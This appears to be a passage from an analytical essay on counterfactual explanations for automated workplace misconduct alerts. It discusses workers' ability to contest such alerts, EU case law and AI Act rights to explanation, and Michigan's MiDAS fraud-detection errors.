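The note that Tešić and Hahn tested is the easiest remedy to implement and the only one aimed specifically at misreadings of counterfactuals. A version for alerts could state that the explanation describes what would have changed the score and is not evidence of why the worker acted or whether they broke a rule. In the experiment, the note changed what people recommended, but nobody had to decide whether to believe the AI, so the note may not reduce over-reliance.

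A warning on every alert may also lose its effect, as the counter-explanations did. The survey took less than nine minutes on average. Participants saw the warning once on its own page and again before they answered, whereas a reviewer might see it thousands of times a year.

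## What the flagged person can learn and contest

The flagged person may want an explanation as much as the reviewer does, whether to understand the decision, contest it or change their behaviour. Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactuals for all three purposes. One counterfactual can serve all of them for a loan applicant, but in a misconduct inquiry, a counterfactual that works as advice can harm the person who is trying to contest the accusation.

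### Advice that sounds like an admission

When a lender explains that an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000 would have been enough, the applicant understands the refusal and can object if the £30,000 is wrong. The applicant can also earn more and apply again. Earning too little is not an offence, so acting on the explanation does the applicant no harm.

Suppose an investigator tells the worker with 150 files and 4 nights that 50 fewer files would have prevented the alert. As advice, this means "copy fewer files next time". But a worker who agrees seems to admit that they made the copies and that 150 was too many, though the company may not have established either.

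Following the advice silently is also risky. Innocent workers and thieves will both copy less after being flagged, whether to avoid another inquiry or to avoid detection. If both are equally likely to do so, the drop in copying is not evidence of guilt, but an investigator might still see it as a sign that the worker had something to hide.

Advice of this kind, or recourse, takes the decision as given. Contesting a decision means arguing that it was wrong in the first place, which usually takes other information:

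| The worker's argument | What would support it | What "50 fewer files" adds |
|---|---|---|
| The log is wrong, or a program made the copies | The log entries and the backup schedule | Shows which entries to check |
| A manager approved the copying | A record of the approval | Shows which approval to look for |
| This is normal in my job | The reference population and figures for colleagues in the same job | Nothing |
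| The detector treats contractors more harshly | A counterfactual that changes only employment status | Nothing, and it may divert attention from the problem |

### A refused phone contract

EU law gives some people a right to an explanation, which the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) defined in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy enough. CK relied on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions.

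The agency told CK only that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had done its duty. CK went to court again, and the new court noticed that the agency's information suggested very good credit, although she had lost a €10 contract because of the actual assessment. The court's expert wanted the agency to disclose CK's data, the formula, the value she received for each factor and the intervals within which different data received the same value. To let CK check this information, the expert also asked for a list of scores that the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

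The CJEU ruled on 27 February 2025 that people in CK's position have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, concisely and intelligibly. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this standard.

In paragraph 62, the CJEU adds that the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far "a variation in the personal data" would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. But the national court decides whether this is enough, and the paragraph concerns profiling like that in CK's case. It also doesn't specify which variation the company must describe. A company could satisfy the wording with "two fewer nights" or "50 fewer files", or with a change so large that it tells the person almost nothing.

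Other parts of the judgment suggest limits. The CJEU says the main purpose of the explanation is to let people express their view and contest the decision. If a company tells the contractor from earlier only about the two nights, it describes a variation but withholds the contractor's best objection, so a court might well find the explanation inadequate. The company must also describe what it "actually applied", which should rule out counterfactuals from a later version of the detector, or from a chatbot whose answers nobody has tested on the detector.

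According to the CJEU, people also have a separate right to access their personal data to check that it is correct. The worker whose clock was wrong could use both rights, one to find the affected sessions and the other to prove the mistake.

### When a person reviews the alert

CK's right to an explanation applies to decisions covered by Article 22 of the GDPR, which are those that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on the person. If a reviewer investigates an alert and a manager then dismisses the worker, the dismissal doesn't seem to rest solely on automated processing.

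The CJEU (2023) had already considered a similar argument in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. SCHUFA gave her the score and broadly outlined its methods but kept the details secret. It said that its customers made the decisions. The CJEU held that the score itself is an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

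The same test could apply to what reviewers do with alerts. The detector has in effect made the decision if a reviewer suspends 43 of 44 flagged workers, but not if the reviewer checks rotas and approvals and clears 40 of them. A company's records of past alerts could therefore help a worker claim the right to an explanation.

However, the SCHUFA judgment may not extend to a company that runs its own detector. The CJEU reasoned partly that, without the ruling, the borrower might have been unable to get an explanation from either the credit agency or the bank. The agency knew how it had calculated the score but did not decide on the loan, while the bank decided but generally did not know how the score was calculated. An employer that both runs the detector and reviews the alerts has all the information, so this problem doesn't arise. An employer that buys scores from a monitoring company is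 closer to the bank in the SCHUFA case. According to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*, the city's data protection commissioner responded to the judgment by noting that AI systems, like credit agencies, often do preparatory work.

The effect on the worker matters too. A suspension is significant, whereas an alert that a reviewer closes after two minutes, without anyone else hearing of it, hardly is.

Article 22 prohibits solely automated decisions with significant effects unless a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. This gives companies good reason to involve a reviewer, which protects workers if the reviewer is careful. But a worker can also lose the explanation because a reviewer was involved, even if the reviewer relied heavily on the detector. Workers have a right of access to their own data whether or not the decision was automated, so they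 can still ask for the log entries and probably for the score.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

*Article 86* of the EU's AI Act, available from the AI Act Service Desk, gives people the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

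Human review of a flag does not remove the right to an explanation under Article 86. Annex III includes systems for monitoring and evaluating workers' behaviour, which plausibly covers insider-threat detectors. Bank customers flagged for fraud may not have this right, because the entry on credit scoring excludes systems that detect financial fraud. Article 86 also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and EU or national law can make exceptions.

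A counterfactual would be only part of such an explanation, because it leaves out what the reviewer checked, how much the alert counted and why the company rejected the worker's account. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that people should learn the system's purpose, the specific data it used and how these led to the outcome. BEUC also wants organisations that refuse an explanation to give their reasons quickly, so that people can decide whether to complain to a regulator.

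It is uncertain whether workers can use Article 86 yet. The AI Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, but shortly before then the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the main obligations for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. The postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the amendments did not change its wording or date, so on a plain reading it has applied since 2 August 2026.

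An employer could object that Article 6, which determines which systems count as high-risk, is among the postponed provisions. No system would legally be high-risk until December 2027, so Article 86 would not apply to any system before then. A worker could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which the amendments left in place.

The employer has a stronger argument in Article 111, as amended. For high-risk systems that were on the market or in use before the new date, the Act covers operators only if the design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this exempts a private employer's existing detector from Article 86 until someone significantly redesigns it. For systems intended for public authorities, the amendments set a deadline of 2 August 2030. The recital on the new dates does not mention Article 86, so the courts may have to decide whether the exemption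 covers it.

Workers may also not know that a system was involved in a decision about them. Stanciu (2025) points to a separate duty in Article 26 to tell people when an Annex III system makes or supports decisions about them. This duty doesn't begin until December 2027 because Article 26 is in Section 3 of Chapter III.

### Accusations of fraud in Michigan

Michigan's experience shows that an automated system can produce many false accusations, and that human involvement may not prevent them. The state's unemployment agency used MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) to look for benefit fraud. According to Michigan Public (2015), MiDAS flagged cases in which a claimant's information did not match the employer's, and a fraud finding could follow without human involvement. The penalty was four times the alleged overpayment, plus interest. In 2014, the agency found fraud in more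 than 26,000 cases, over five times the yearly average.

The agency stopped using the computer to decide cases in August 2015 and later reviewed unappealed findings from the previous two years. The table combines the agency's figures as reported by MIRS News Service and in WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017).

| Who decided | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
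|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| An investigator, after the computer raised the case | about 22,600 | 44% |
| Total | 62,784 | 70% (about 44,000) |

An earlier count, which covered fewer cases, gave an even higher error rate. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the state had overturned 20,965 of the first 22,427 computer-made findings it reviewed, or 93%.

The investigators' lower error rate does not prove that they prevented mistakes, since they may have received different kinds of cases. Roughly 9,900 of the findings that involved an investigator were still wrong. If a similar system operated in the EU, Article 22 might give people no right to an explanation in these cases.

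Many of the errors came from averaging wages that employers reported by the quarter. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had originally done this in 72% of the reversals in an interim review of cases with some staff involvement, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Suppose someone earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, lost the job and truthfully reported no earnings after that. Averaging gives $500 for every week, so the claimant appears to have hidden wages for eight weeks.

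MiDAS did not provide counterfactual explanations, so the case can't show whether they would have helped. It also looked for mismatches, not unusual records. But the averaging example shows how much the choice of counterfactual could matter, because changing either side removes the mismatch:

- "There would have been no finding if our wage figure for week nine had been $0." The claimant can see the mistake and disprove it with payslips.
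- "There would have been no finding if you had reported $500 for week nine." This is equally true, but it suggests that the claimant lied, and following it would have meant reporting wages that didn't exist.

A method that changes only what the person controls would return the second. This would hide the agency's error and give an innocent claimant what looks like a reason for the accusation.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency began refunding more than $20.8 million, according to the agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The dispute continued for years, and in the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), benefit recipients alleged that the agency had violated their constitutional right to due process (fair procedures).

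### Reasons to withhold an explanation

An employer might refuse to explain an alert because the explanation would expose other people's data. This is a risk if the counterfactual is a colleague's actual record. An invented record can also reveal a colleague's behavior, since in a payroll team of two, "the rest of your team never logs in at night" describes one identifiable person. The employer can reduce the risk by comparing the flagged person with a larger group or giving a range of values, or by adding noise, as Azam and colleagues did.

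Another objection is that explanations reveal trade secrets. One worker's explanation is unlikely to give the method away, though a union that collected many might learn much more. The two-column detector has a straight-line boundary, so anyone who knows that it is straight can work out the whole boundary from two points on it, such as the records with 150 files and 2 nights and with 100 files and 4 nights. A detector with 20 columns and an equally simple rule would take 20 suitable points, and most real detectors are more complicated.

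In CK's case, the CJEU held that a company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's protected data must give the information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. The CJEU also rejected an Austrian rule that normally denied access when this would compromise a trade secret. For alerts, a regulator could run the worker's corrected record through a stored copy of the detector and tell the worker only whether the alert remained, without revealing the formula or anyone else's records.

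The most important objection to explaining misconduct alerts is that an explanation can teach people to avoid detection. This is less of a problem in credit scoring, because a customer who pays off debts to improve a score has usually become a safer borrower. An insider who learns that two fewer nights would have prevented an alert can take the same 150 files next month in two nights instead of four. The insider whom the detector missed could learn this from a flagged colleague. An early explanation might also give a guilty person time to delete evidence.

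These are good reasons to delay an explanation during a covert inquiry, but weaker reasons to refuse one after the employer has made an accusation. By then, the person knows about the suspicion, and the employer can preserve the logs and watch the account in other ways. The employer can also identify the entries behind the alert without disclosing the threshold. A worker who is told "The alert depended on the files copied on these four nights" can produce an approval or point out a clock error, but doesn't learn how many files they could have copied without triggering the alert.

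Secrecy also does harm, mostly to innocent people. In the company with 44 flagged workers, withholding every explanation keeps information from 4 insiders and 40 people who did nothing wrong. Some of those 40 may be the only ones who know why their records look unusual, but they can't explain unless they are told which records are in question.
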